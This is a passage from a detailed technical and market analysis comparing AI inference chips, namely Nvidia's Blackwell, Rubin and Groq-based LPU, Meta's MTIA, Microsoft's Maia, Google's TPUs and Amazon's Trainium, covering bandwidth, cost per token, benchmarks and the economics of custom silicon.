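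Microsoft's main claim for Maia 300, which is not yet in production, is that it will deliver 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". This is a smaller advantage than the 1.7-fold one Microsoft reports for Maia 200, although the new chip is supposed to be over 2.5 times as efficient as the old one. These figures are consistent only if the workloads differ or if the GPUs compared with Maia 300 are about three times as efficient as those compared with Maia 200. Microsoft may therefore be comparing Maia 300 with the GPUs it will compete with in 2027, which would be the fairer test. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners have questioned the 40% claim.

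Microsoft plans to deploy several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027 and to make them the main inference system for its own products. At 167 kilowatts per rack, one gigawatt would power about 575,000 Maia 300 chips, not counting the power used by cooling equipment outside the racks. Peddie says Microsoft has not disclosed what share of its AI work the chips will handle and has named no outside customers for them.

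## Nvidia's own inference hardware

Hyperscalers judge their custom accelerators against the Nvidia hardware they could buy instead. In December 2026 that hardware is Blackwell, the GPU generation used in most published comparisons, and its successor, Vera Rubin. Nvidia also sells a chip built only for inference, based on technology from the chip company Groq.

### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Nvidia's main product in both generations is a rack of 72 GPUs that form a single scale-up domain. The table takes its specifications from Nvidia's pages for the GB300 NVL72, which is the Blackwell Ultra rack, and the Vera Rubin NVL72. The memory and 4-bit figures for the original Blackwell come from HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Blackwell Ultra GB300 Amped With 288GB Of HBM3e*. The last three rows apply the earlier decode formulas, with one-byte weights unless stated otherwise.

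| | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity per GPU | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth per GPU | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| 4-bit PFLOPS per GPU | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| 8-bit PFLOPS per GPU | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| HBM bandwidth per rack | 576 TB/s | 576 TB/s | about 1,400 TB/s |
| Threshold batch, 8-bit | 313 | 313 | 456 |
| Threshold batch, 4-bit weights | 313 | 469 | 456 |
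| Decode for one user, 70 billion weights | 114 tokens/s | 114 tokens/s | 274 tokens/s |

Nvidia advertises 50 PFLOPS of 4-bit inference for Rubin, but that figure assumes the chip can skip weights that are zero. Meta's MTIA 200 had a similar feature, which went largely unused. Nvidia's 8-bit figure for the Blackwell Ultra rack, 720 PFLOPS, appears to rest on the same assumption, so the table uses half that figure. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms that 8-bit speed did not change between Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra.

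Blackwell Ultra added memory and 4-bit arithmetic but no memory bandwidth, so it can serve more users than the first Blackwell but cannot generate each user's tokens any faster. Rubin has the same memory capacity as Blackwell Ultra and 2.4 times the bandwidth. In the worked example with 8,000 tokens of context per user, both chips have room for 166 users, and each user gets at most 28 tokens per second on Blackwell Ultra and 67 on Rubin.

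Rubin's bandwidth is lower than Nvidia first promised. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* listed 22 TB/s from eight stacks of HBM4. The current figure works out to 2.4 TB/s per stack, slightly more than Meta's MTIA 450 and Microsoft's Maia 300 will need. Memory this fast is therefore already in production, but Meta and Microsoft will have to compete with Nvidia for it.

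Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president in charge of data-centre computing, explained the rack's design at the company's GTC conference in March. According to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026), the GPUs communicate through switches in the middle of the rack, over more than 5,000 copper cables. Short copper links are cheaper than optical ones and use less power. Nvidia adopted liquid cooling partly to pack the GPUs close enough together for copper to work. Nvidia has a prototype that joins 576 GPUs, though Buck said today's models would not benefit from it.

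Blackwell Ultra systems began shipping in the second half of 2025, according to Introl's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and B300*. Vera Rubin followed in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. It brought in $20 billion that quarter, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, reports that Vera Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. By comparison, only a dozen samples of Meta's MTIA 450 existed in September.

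### The Groq deal

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's inference technology and hired much of its staff. Groq called the licence non-exclusive and said that its founder, Jonathan Ross, and president, Sunny Madra, would join Nvidia. Groq said it would stay independent and keep running its cloud service.

Groq did not disclose the price, according to The American Bazaar. In *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), SemiAnalysis puts the price at $20 billion and describes the deal as an acquisition in all but legal form. A formal takeover would have faced an antitrust review, which SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia would probably have failed. The licence gave Nvidia the staff and designs immediately, and Nvidia (2026) announced a product based on the designs less than three months later.

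That product is the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit). Nvidia had almost no part in its design. Groq's second-generation LPU never reached the market because its links to other chips could not run at the advertised speed. Nvidia therefore went straight to the third generation. Samsung makes the chip, which has no HBM. Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia can therefore produce LPUs without giving up any of its scarce HBM or manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

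### Why SRAM is fast and small

An LPU keeps its working data in 500 MB of SRAM on the processor die. SRAM holds much less data than DRAM in the same area, because an SRAM cell usually takes six transistors to store one bit, whereas a DRAM cell takes one transistor and a capacitor. But designers can split SRAM into many small blocks beside the arithmetic units, and the processor can read all the blocks at the same time over very short wires. Data from HBM has to enter through a limited number of connections at the edge of the die.

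Nvidia gives the LPU's SRAM bandwidth as 150 TB/s, almost eight times that of Rubin's HBM. An LPU can read its entire memory in 3.3 microseconds, while a Rubin GPU needs 15 milliseconds. But it would take 576 LPUs to match the memory capacity of one Rubin GPU, which is more than two of the 256-LPU racks that Nvidia sells as LPX.

The LPU also has low arithmetic throughput, about 1.2 PFLOPS at 8-bit precision. By the threshold formula, arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch size of 4. For a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, the threshold rises to 64. LPUs can therefore generate tokens very quickly for a few users at a time, but they are poorly suited to serving many users at once.

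Before the deal, Groq's customers ran whole models on LPUs. Buck said this could reach 1,000 tokens per second but took too many chips to be economical. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills about eight LPX racks, and each user's KV cache needs additional space. With Llama 3 70B and one-byte numbers, the cache for a single 400,000-token conversation would take up 131 LPUs, over half a rack.

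### How a GPU and an LPU divide one request

Nvidia's solution is to keep the caches on GPUs and put only weights on the LPUs. Nvidia's technical account describes the process, which its Dynamo software coordinates:

1. Rubin GPUs run prefill and store the prompt's KV cache in their HBM.
2. To generate a token, the GPUs run the attention step of the first layer, which reads the cache. In a mixture-of-experts model, they also choose the experts.
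3. The GPUs send the intermediate values to the LPUs that hold those experts' weights.
4. The LPUs run the feed-forward step and send the results back.
5. The GPUs start the next layer, and the cycle repeats until the last layer produces the token.

The work is divided this way because the two steps use memory differently. Every user has a separate cache, so larger batches barely improve a GPU's efficiency in attention. The feed-forward weights are the same for everyone and never change, so software can plan exactly when each LPU will read and multiply them. Moving these weights off the GPUs also leaves more HBM for caches, so the system can serve more users and give each expert more tokens.

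The difficulty is that data must constantly move between the two kinds of chip. In a model with 80 layers, it crosses 160 times for each token. At 1,000 tokens per second, each crossing and the computation that follows would have to take about 6 microseconds on average. Meta needed about that long just for one small exchange within a rack of MTIA 300s. Patel and colleagues describe keeping the hardware busy despite the delays by splitting the batch, so that the GPUs work on one part while the LPUs work on another. This raises total output but does not shorten the wait for any one user.

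Speculative decoding relaxes the time limit. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than generating a single token. LPUs can also run the draft model, but it needs its own KV cache and can take up tens of gigabytes, so the LPX rack has slower DDR5 memory for such cases.

Buck said that two LPX racks and one Vera Rubin rack could do work that would take dozens of LPX racks on their own. But two LPX racks have only 256 GB of SRAM, and a trillion weights take 500 GB even at 4 bits. A model of that size would need about four LPX racks or have to keep some of its weights elsewhere. Buck did mention using up to four LPX racks per Vera Rubin rack.

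LPX entered full production in August 2026, with the cloud company Nebius as its first customer. Nvidia reported 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough to fit in a quarter of one rack. That result does not show how fast the system runs the trillion-weight models for which Nvidia mainly promotes it.

Buck also said LPX would add no value for offline inference, recommendation systems, ordinary and reasoning chatbots, or deep research, which make up most of the demand. Those jobs can all run on Rubin GPUs. The LPU's closest rival is therefore Amazon's Trainium3SR, while Rubin remains the main competitor of MTIA, Maia 300 and Google's TPU 8i.

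### Rubin CPX, the shelved prefill chip

Nvidia first planned a dedicated chip for prefill, Rubin CPX, which it announced in 2025 and meant to release at the end of 2026. Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* lists 30 PFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic, probably including operations on zeros that the chip skips, and 128 GB of GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards. Counted the same way, Rubin has 50 PFLOPS. Prefill depends on arithmetic, so a prefill chip can do without expensive HBM.

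At GTC in March, Buck said that Nvidia had "pulled CPX" to concentrate on decode with the LPU. Lockwood calls the chip cancelled, while CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* describes it as on hold. Buck's account is closer to CRN's, since he still thought CPX was a good idea and suggested that Nvidia would return to it in the next generation. He said that CPX would have made prefill cheaper, but that operators can already shorten prefill by adding ordinary GPUs. Adding GPUs speeds up decode much less.

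### Cost per token

Nvidia's main argument against cheaper chips is that buyers should compare the cost per token, not the price of the chip. In its example, which uses the DeepSeek-R1 model, an H200 from the older Hopper generation costs $1.41 an hour and produces 90 tokens per second. A GPU in a GB300 rack costs $2.65 an hour and produces 6,000 tokens per second, so each token costs about 1/35 as much.

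The principle is sound, but the example compares only Nvidia chips. Two of the GB300's advantages over the H200 are 4-bit arithmetic and a scale-up domain of 72 GPUs instead of 8, and Meta's MTIA 400 has both.

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's chief executive claimed more broadly that no platform in the world had better performance relative to total cost of ownership. He also said that Google and Amazon would not submit their chips to SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. Amazon has since submitted Trainium3 to another SemiAnalysis benchmark, where it beat Nvidia's Blackwell-based GB300 on performance per dollar but lost to Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. Huang's claim was therefore too strong for Blackwell, though it may hold for Vera Rubin.

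Nvidia says that Vera Rubin cuts the cost per token to a tenth of Blackwell's, based on a comparison with the older GB200 rack on one model at high response speeds. Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth and 3.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of that rack's GPUs, so most of a tenfold gain would have to come from other changes, such as faster links and better software. Customers with less demanding workloads would probably see a smaller gain.

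### CUDA

CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, includes a compiler and libraries of finished kernels, such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices and NCCL for communication between GPUs. Among the reasons Huang gave to build on CUDA is that developers can trust that an error is more likely to be in their own code than in Nvidia's. He also said their programs run on several hundred million GPUs, in every large cloud and in companies' own data centres.

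Dwarkesh Patel objected that five hyperscalers provide about 60% of Nvidia's revenue, and that companies that large can write their own kernels. Huang replied that most of the GPUs in their clouds serve outside customers, who want CUDA. He added that Nvidia's engineers often double the speed of an AI lab's software. His point about outside customers is persuasive for Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out many GPUs, but hardly applies to Meta's own apps.

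There is good evidence that Nvidia's engineering is valuable. Buck said that over four months, a team used 1.2 million GPU-hours of experiments to make DeepSeek-style models run four times as fast on the same GPUs. At $2.65 an hour, the rate in Nvidia's own example, those GPU-hours would cost about $3 million. A hyperscaler could easily afford that, but Nvidia also has 400 engineers on such work.

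Huang said that Nvidia uses AI heavily to write kernels, as Meta does with KernelEvolve. Google and Amazon have made it much easier to move PyTorch models to their chips. So CUDA's advantage is shrinking fastest for a few heavily used models, where tuning saves more than it costs. It is still large for researchers and small companies, who cannot spend eight months on one model as Meta did with MTIA 200.

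Huang also said that neither TPUs nor Trainium would be growing without Anthropic, which he called "a unique instance, not a trend". This was an exaggeration, since Google trains Gemini on TPUs. Meta now runs models on TPUs too, and OpenAI has committed to about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

### A new generation every year

Huang promised customers a new system every year: Vera Rubin in 2026, Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. He challenged them to name another chip team they could stake their business on, and noted that companies had cancelled many custom chips.

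The record mostly supports him. Nvidia delivered Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the roadmap was on track. Microsoft's Maia 200 slipped by at least six months, Meta dropped Olympus, and Google's eighth-generation TPUs were still not generally available in mid-November. Nvidia's roadmap is not fully dependable either, since the company shelved CPX and lowered Rubin's bandwidth. Meta's planned pace of a chip every six months would be faster than Nvidia's, but Meta has not yet shown that it can sustain that pace.

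### Flexibility, and Meta's opposing argument

Huang's last argument is that models keep changing. He said manufacturing improvements make chips only about 25% better each year, so larger gains have to come from new algorithms, and developers need programmable hardware to invent them. He mentioned new forms of attention and models that combine text generation with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Dwarkesh Patel countered that AI consists mostly of predictable matrix multiplications, so TPUs don't have to devote chip area to the scheduling hardware that GPUs have.

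MTIA 200 is the clearest evidence for Huang's argument. Meta designed it before ChatGPT, and it was too slow at decode for even a small language model. Model design can also favour Nvidia. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel says that DeepSeek designed its model's experts to suit Hopper GPUs and that the model runs poorly on TPUs. But he argues that the largest gains come from designing models and hardware together. Google can do this with Gemini and its TPUs, so flexibility matters less to a company that controls both.

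Meta argues the opposite, that GPUs built for large-scale pretraining cost more than inference requires. The specifications partly support this. With 166 users in the worked example, Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic units would be busy about 9% of the time during decode, compared with 21% for MTIA 450. Nvidia's own plans also support it, since the LPU and CPX each leave out hardware that one phase of inference does not need.

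However, idle arithmetic units do not slow decode. Rubin has slightly more memory bandwidth than MTIA 450 and should be a little faster at decode. Operators can also switch Rubin to prefill or training when demand changes. Meta's argument therefore depends on MTIA 450 being cheaper to own, but Meta has not published the cost of either system.

Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme lets customers who build their own accelerators connect them to Nvidia's links, switches and racks. An operator could use the same rack design for custom chips and Nvidia GPUs, and change the mix as supply allows. Nvidia would lose some GPU sales but keep selling the surrounding equipment.

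## How the chips compare

Meta's MTIA 450 and Nvidia's Rubin GPU have almost the same memory bandwidth, but Rubin reached the market months before MTIA 450 is due. A fair comparison needs dates as well as specifications. In the table below, speeds are theoretical peaks for one chip and leave out any gain from skipping zeros. The figures for Meta's chips are from Tom's Hardware, and most of those for TPU 8i are from Gupta and Mugazambi.

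| Chip | Volume deployment | HBM | Bandwidth | 8-bit PFLOPS | 4-bit PFLOPS | Power | Largest scale-up domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 400 | Production due September 2026, deployment unconfirmed | 288 GB | 9.2 TB/s | 6 | 12 | 1,200 W | 72 |
| MTIA 450 | Planned for first half of 2027 | 288 GB | 18.4 TB/s | 7 | 21 | 1,400 W | 72 |
| MTIA 500 | Planned for end of 2027 | 384–512 GB | 27.6 TB/s | 10 | 30 | 1,700 W | 72 |
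| Google Ironwood | Late 2025 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 4.6 | no 4-bit hardware | about 1,100 W | 9,216 |
| Google TPU 8i | "Coming soon" in November 2026 | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 10.1 | 10.1 | – | 1,152 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 2.5 | 2.5 | – | 144 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | From January 2026 | 216 GB | 7 TB/s | 5.1 | 10.1 | 750 W | 6,144 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | Second half of 2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 5 | 15 | 1,400 W | 72 |
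| Nvidia Rubin | Quarter ending October 2026 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 17.5 | 35 | – | 72 |

### Where the figures differ in kind

The 4-bit column is the least consistent across chips. Trainium3 gains no speed from 4-bit arithmetic, and TPU 8i's 8-bit figure is uncertain because it comes from a press report. Nvidia's 4-bit format also rounds more finely than the MX4 format that Meta and Amazon use, so a model may lose quality in MX4 that it would keep in Nvidia's format.

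In November, Tom's Hardware compared Nvidia's Rubin with Google's two-chip TPU 8i Max. It listed 50 PFLOPS for Rubin and about 20 for the TPU, with bandwidth of 22 TB/s and about 17.2 TB/s. Nvidia's advertised 50 PFLOPS counts calculations the chip skips because they involve zeros, and the 22 TB/s figure is outdated. Using the figures in the table, Rubin has 1.7 times the TPU's arithmetic speed instead of 2.5 times, and 12% more bandwidth instead of 28%.

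The power figures cover different things. Meta and Nvidia give the maximum for one module. The Ironwood figure is a pod's total power divided by its 9,216 chips, so it may include other equipment. Link speeds, which the table omits, are also hard to compare because Meta counts traffic in one direction and warns that some vendors count both, which doubles the number.

### Three ratios

| Chip | Bandwidth per watt | Operations per byte, 8-bit | Operations per byte, 4-bit | Bandwidth per scale-up domain |
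|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 400 | 7.7 GB/s | 652 | 1,304 | 662 TB/s |
| MTIA 450 | 13.1 GB/s | 380 | 1,141 | 1,325 TB/s |
| MTIA 500 | 16.2 GB/s | 362 | 1,087 | 1,987 TB/s |
| Ironwood | about 6.8 GB/s | 624 | – | 67,900 TB/s |
| TPU 8i | – | 1,174 | 1,174 | 8,800 TB/s (1,024 active chips) |
| Trainium3 | – | 514 | 514 | 706 TB/s |
| Maia 200 | 9.3 GB/s | about 725 | 1,443 | 43,000 TB/s |
| Blackwell Ultra | 5.7 GB/s | 625 | 1,875 | 576 TB/s |
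| Rubin | – | 911 | 1,823 | 1,382 TB/s |

Bandwidth per watt indicates how much decode an operator can get from a fixed supply of electricity. MTIA 500 has 2.8 times the bandwidth per watt of Blackwell Ultra, but it is due about two years later and will use newer memory. Rubin is a better comparison for MTIA 450. To match MTIA 450's ratio, Rubin would have to draw no more than about 1,460 watts, which is unlikely, since Blackwell Ultra draws up to 1,400 watts with less than half of Rubin's bandwidth.

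The ratio leaves out CPUs, switches and cooling. It is also based on maximum power, which a chip may not reach during decode, when most of its multipliers are idle.

A low number of operations per byte suits decode, while a high one suits prefill, training and very large batches. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, Google made this point in August by comparing its inference chip, TPU 8i, which has eight stacks of HBM, with its training chip, TPU 8t, which has six. In 4-bit arithmetic, TPU 8t can do 1,930 operations per byte, compared with 1,174 for TPU 8i.

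A chip with a low ratio can still be slow. Trainium3 has one of the lowest ratios in the table but also the least bandwidth, so a single Trainium3 is the slowest of these chips at decode. Rubin has a high ratio but more memory bandwidth than any of the others except MTIA 500. Its surplus arithmetic capacity adds to its cost but doesn't slow decode.

The total memory bandwidth of a scale-up domain limits how fast its chips can read a model they share. A Blackwell Ultra rack could read a trillion one-byte weights in 1.7 milliseconds, and an MTIA 450 rack in 0.75. Comparing total bandwidth is misleading for very large domains. An Ironwood pod has 118 times the bandwidth of a Blackwell Ultra rack, but spreading one copy of a model over its 9,216 chips would leave them waiting for one another most of the time, so an operator would run many copies instead. Ironwood's smaller pod of 256 chips has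 about 1,890 TB/s, which is much closer to the bandwidth of the racks.

Typical installations can also be smaller than the maximum. The 64-chip version of Trainium3 has 314 TB/s, and a single rack of 48 Maia 200s has 336 TB/s.

### What each chip competes with when it arrives

Ironwood, Trainium3 and Maia 200 reached data centres within months of Blackwell Ultra. Ironwood has 92% of Blackwell Ultra's bandwidth and nearly the same 8-bit speed. Maia 200 has 88% of the bandwidth and a slightly higher 8-bit speed, at about half the power. Trainium3 has 61% of the bandwidth and half the 8-bit speed.

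MTIA 400 compares less well with Nvidia's chips now than when Meta announced it in March. At the time, XPU.pub compared it with Blackwell. MTIA 400 has 15% more bandwidth than Blackwell and is 20% faster at 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Rubin has since gone on sale, with 2.1 times MTIA 400's bandwidth and 2.9 times its 8-bit speed.

TPU 8i will also compete with Rubin. It was expected to be generally available by the end of 2026, according to XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8*. It has 45% of Rubin's bandwidth, but Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) predict in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, a report for SemiAnalysis, that it will be competitive with Rubin racks, citing its 4-bit hardware and new network. Their prediction probably depends on Google's chip being cheaper.

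Meta wrote in March 2026 that MTIA 450's memory bandwidth was "much higher than that of existing leading commercial products". This was true at the time, since MTIA 450 has 2.3 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. But MTIA 450 was still only a design, and Nvidia had announced Rubin in January with a planned bandwidth of 22 TB/s.

The statement will no longer hold when MTIA 450 reaches data centres in the first half of 2027. With 18.4 TB/s of bandwidth, MTIA 450 will nearly match the leading commercial chip, Nvidia's Rubin, which has 4% more even after Nvidia lowered its figure to 19.2 TB/s. Microsoft's Maia 300, also due in 2027, will have 18 TB/s. Rubin is still 2.5 times as fast as MTIA 450 in 8-bit arithmetic and 1.7 times as fast in 4-bit. Tom's Hardware lists AMD's MI455X at 40 PFLOPS in 4-bit, nearly twice MTIA 450's 21.

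Now Finance's *Meta:明年上半年將部署AI晶片Arke* reports that Song, the head of Meta's chip programme, expects the new chips to outperform Nvidia's processors per watt and per dollar. The bandwidth-per-watt estimate makes the per-watt claim plausible for decode, but Meta has published nothing that would let outsiders check the per-dollar claim.

MTIA 500 has a better chance of leading on bandwidth. At 27.6 TB/s, it would exceed Rubin by 44% and Amazon's target for Trainium4 by 13%. But Meta plans to deploy it at the end of 2027, and Nvidia has promised Rubin's successor, Vera Rubin Ultra, for the same year.

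### Which chips have benchmark results

The best-known public test is MLPerf Inference, run by the industry group MLCommons. Companies submit results for a fixed set of models, and others can reproduce them. Version 6.0, published on 1 April 2026, has eleven tests, five of them new or updated. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that the round covered chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Google did not submit Ironwood, and no other hyperscaler submitted its own chips.

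Even the three vendors that took part are hard to compare. Only Nvidia submitted results for every model, and AMD left out DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced one. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that the companies also used different models, scenarios and system sizes, and that each emphasised the numbers that suited it.

InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis reruns as software improves, is more useful here because it has begun to include custom accelerators. In February 2026 it still covered only Nvidia and AMD hardware (Patel, Quilici and Shan, *InferenceX v2*, 2026). One of its two kinds of test uses prompts and answers of fixed length. The other, AgentX, replays coding agents' sessions, including the pauses between steps, helper agents that run in parallel, and repeated use of the same KV cache (SemiAnalysis, *About InferenceX*).

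Ironwood's first results came out in September 2026. The tests used Qwen3.5, with 397 billion weights in FP8, and each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Each type of chip ran prefill and decode on the same machines and generated one token at a time.

| | Ironwood | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens/s per user | 18.1 cents | 22.2 cents | 27.6 cents |
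| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | 9.8 cents | 10.6 cents | 13.2 cents |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens/s per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Mean time to first token with 256 simultaneous requests | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

These totals include input tokens, which make up eight-ninths of the traffic. An Ironwood that processes 9,364 tokens per second therefore generates about 1,040 output tokens per second. Dividing the full cost by output tokens alone raises it from 18.1 cents to about $1.63 per million tokens.

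Most of Ironwood's advantage comes from its lower estimated cost. At 20 tokens per second per user, its throughput is only 5% higher than that of either Nvidia chip, but it produces 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. The Nvidia chips have higher throughput at most other speeds, and the B200 is also cheaper per token when the median response time is around 30 seconds. Users of Ironwood wait longer for the first token when the system is busy.

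The near tie between the B200 and the B300, the Blackwell Ultra chip, is expected, since both have the same bandwidth and 8-bit speed. The results depend heavily on the number format. Ibarra and colleagues say that Nvidia's GPUs remain ahead of Ironwood when they run the model in 4 bits, with some loss of quality.

Nvidia also does better when it can use a whole rack and separate prefill from decode. Compared with a GB300 NVL72 set up this way, Ironwood was competitive at short and long response times. At response times in between, the Nvidia system had about 30% better performance per dollar, even though the comparison used Google's internal cost for Ironwood, which is lower than the price customers pay. Google's software for outside customers could not yet separate the two phases efficiently, so Ibarra and colleagues expect the gap to close.

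Google's engineers chose the model and spent hundreds of hours optimising for it. The software was in private beta, so customers could not have reproduced the results immediately. But Nvidia's engineers also tune heavily for popular models.

Trainium3's results come from AgentX and put it ahead of the GB300 NVL72 on performance per dollar but behind Vera Rubin. They don't show how it ranks against Ironwood, because the models, formats and request lengths all differ.

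Neither InferenceX nor the April round of MLPerf has results for MTIA 400, 450 or 500, TPU 8i or Maia 200. MTIA 450, MTIA 500 and TPU 8i are too new, and outsiders cannot rent MTIA 400 or Maia 200, so they have to rely on what Meta and Microsoft publish. Microsoft has reported some measured speeds for Maia 200, while Meta has given only peak figures for MTIA 400.

### Why peak figures predict served tokens poorly

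Chips can run far below their peak in a real service, as Ironwood's results show. Qwen3.5 uses about 17 billion of its weights for each token, so 9,364 tokens per second require about 0.32 PFLOPS, not counting attention. That is 7% of Ironwood's 8-bit peak, and the B300 reached about 6% of its own.

Low use of the arithmetic units is normal in decode, but the system did not reach its memory bandwidth limit either. The test appears to have used four chips, which software treats as eight devices. Four Ironwoods can read all 397 GB of weights in under 14 milliseconds, but at this setting each user received a token only about every 50 milliseconds. Processing new prompts, communication between chips, and software inefficiencies took up the rest of the time.

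Small delays in communication add up because they recur in every layer. Google's software originally sent two small sets of routing data separately before each expert layer. Merging them saved about 80 microseconds per layer. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 58 such layers, that saves about 4.6 milliseconds for each token a user receives.

The same effect could limit the benefit of MTIA 450's main improvement, its doubled memory bandwidth. Suppose a rack of 72 chips reads a trillion one-byte weights for every step, and the chips exchange results 240 times, as in the earlier Llama example. At the 6 microseconds per exchange that Meta measured on MTIA 300, the exchanges take 1.4 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes 1.5 milliseconds on MTIA 400 and 0.75 on MTIA 450. If reading and exchanges do not overlap, doubling the bandwidth shortens the step by only about a quarter. Exchanges may be faster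 on the newer racks than on MTIA 300, but they probably take as long on MTIA 450 as on MTIA 400, because both use the same network.

Software can change results more than a new generation of hardware does. Ibarra and colleagues describe a change to how Ironwood divides attention into blocks, which raised decode throughput on a very small model by 49%. The old setting had left almost no room on the chip to fetch the next block in advance. For some models, half of the KV cache had been padding, and rearranging it doubled the number of tokens that fit in memory. At 128 simultaneous requests, this raised throughput by 16.5% and cut the median wait for the first token by 95%, because requests no longer had to queue for space.

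Performance also depends on the model's dimensions. Narrow attention heads leave much of Ironwood's multiplier grid idle, whereas GPUs work with smaller blocks, so very little of their hardware is wasted. Optimising a model for the TPU takes weeks if its dimensions suit the chip; otherwise, it may need new kernels before it can match a GPU.

The 4% difference in bandwidth between MTIA 450 and Rubin is far too small to show which will serve more tokens. Nvidia has spent years tuning its software, while Meta received its first dozen MTIA 450 samples in September. But Meta can tune its software for the few models it runs most.

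### What sets Meta apart

Meta designs MTIA for its own apps, while Google and Amazon also have to satisfy outside customers. According to ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk, Google now gives cloud customers' workloads more weight in its designs. Microsoft is closest to Meta because it uses Maia mainly for its own products, but it also has to run models that OpenAI designed.

Meta has more freedom because it is the only user of its chips. It can add its own number formats, as it has in MTIA 450, without persuading anyone else to adopt them, and it can change its models to suit the chip. But if a chip turns out badly or Meta's demand falls short, no outside customers can take up the spare capacity. Meta also gets less help from outside programmers, although it uses open-source tools such as PyTorch and vLLM to limit this.

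The second difference is that Meta's chips must also serve recommendation models. Meta says that MTIA 450 and 500, though designed first for generative inference, can also train and run these models. The company could therefore still use the chips if its AI assistants attract less traffic than it expects. Google has large recommendation workloads too, but in its eighth generation only the training chip kept the SparseCores, which handle embedding lookups.

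Using one family of chips for both jobs may cost Meta some of its earlier savings. MTIA 200 used cheap LPDDR memory, but all four newer chips use more expensive HBM. A small ranking model would gain little from MTIA 450's 18.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, but Meta would still pay for it. Larger models might make better use of the memory. Meta has announced no low-cost successor to MTIA 200, so it may keep the old chips for small models for some time.

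Meta also plans to release new chips more often than any other company in this comparison. Nvidia releases a new system every year, and according to XPU.pub, Google has moved to a yearly pace after a three-year gap between its third and fourth generations. Amazon took about a year to go from Trainium2 to Trainium3 and expects to take nearly two to reach Trainium4. Microsoft announced Maia 200 more than two years after Maia 100. Google's four TPU systems of 2026 come closest to Meta's plan, but they use only two chip designs. Tom's Hardware quotes Google as saying that this modular approach lets it deliver specialised systems in months instead of years.

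Meta's frequent releases would help it recover from a chip that arrives behind the competition. MTIA 400 has less than half of Rubin's bandwidth, and a company on a two-year cycle would keep that disadvantage until late 2028. Meta expects to close almost the whole gap with MTIA 450 in the first half of 2027. But the plan leaves little room for delay. When Meta announced MTIA 400, it had more bandwidth than anything Nvidia sold, but it lost that lead before public reports had confirmed any deployment. If MTIA 450 slips by six months, it could be competing with Vera Rubin Ultra instead of Rubin.

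## Why four companies chose to build their own chips

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta most often cite cost as their reason for designing their own chips rather than only buying GPUs. Coburn and colleagues write that Meta built MTIA for a much lower total cost of ownership and for protection against "unpredictable GPU supplies". In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that nearly all AI had so far run on Nvidia chips but that customers wanted better price-performance.

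### Nvidia's margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Of every $100 customers paid, about $25 went to production and $8 to research, sales and administration, leaving $67 of operating profit.

Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At Nvidia's average margin, about $45 billion of this was gross profit. A company that designs its own chip can keep some of that money, but it still has to pay for manufacturing, memory and its own engineers, and usually for a design partner that takes its own margin.

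Amazon expects Trainium, at scale, to save it tens of billions of dollars of capital spending a year and to give it an operating margin several percentage points higher than if it relied on other companies' chips for inference. According to Jassy's letter, Trainium2 offers about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, so the same work costs about 23% less. At that rate, saving $20 billion a year would mean replacing about $87 billion of GPU purchases, or 40% of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. Trainium3's price-performance is 30–40% better than Trainium2's, and Amazon's own savings may be larger than those it passes on to customers, but the forecast still assumes a very large programme.

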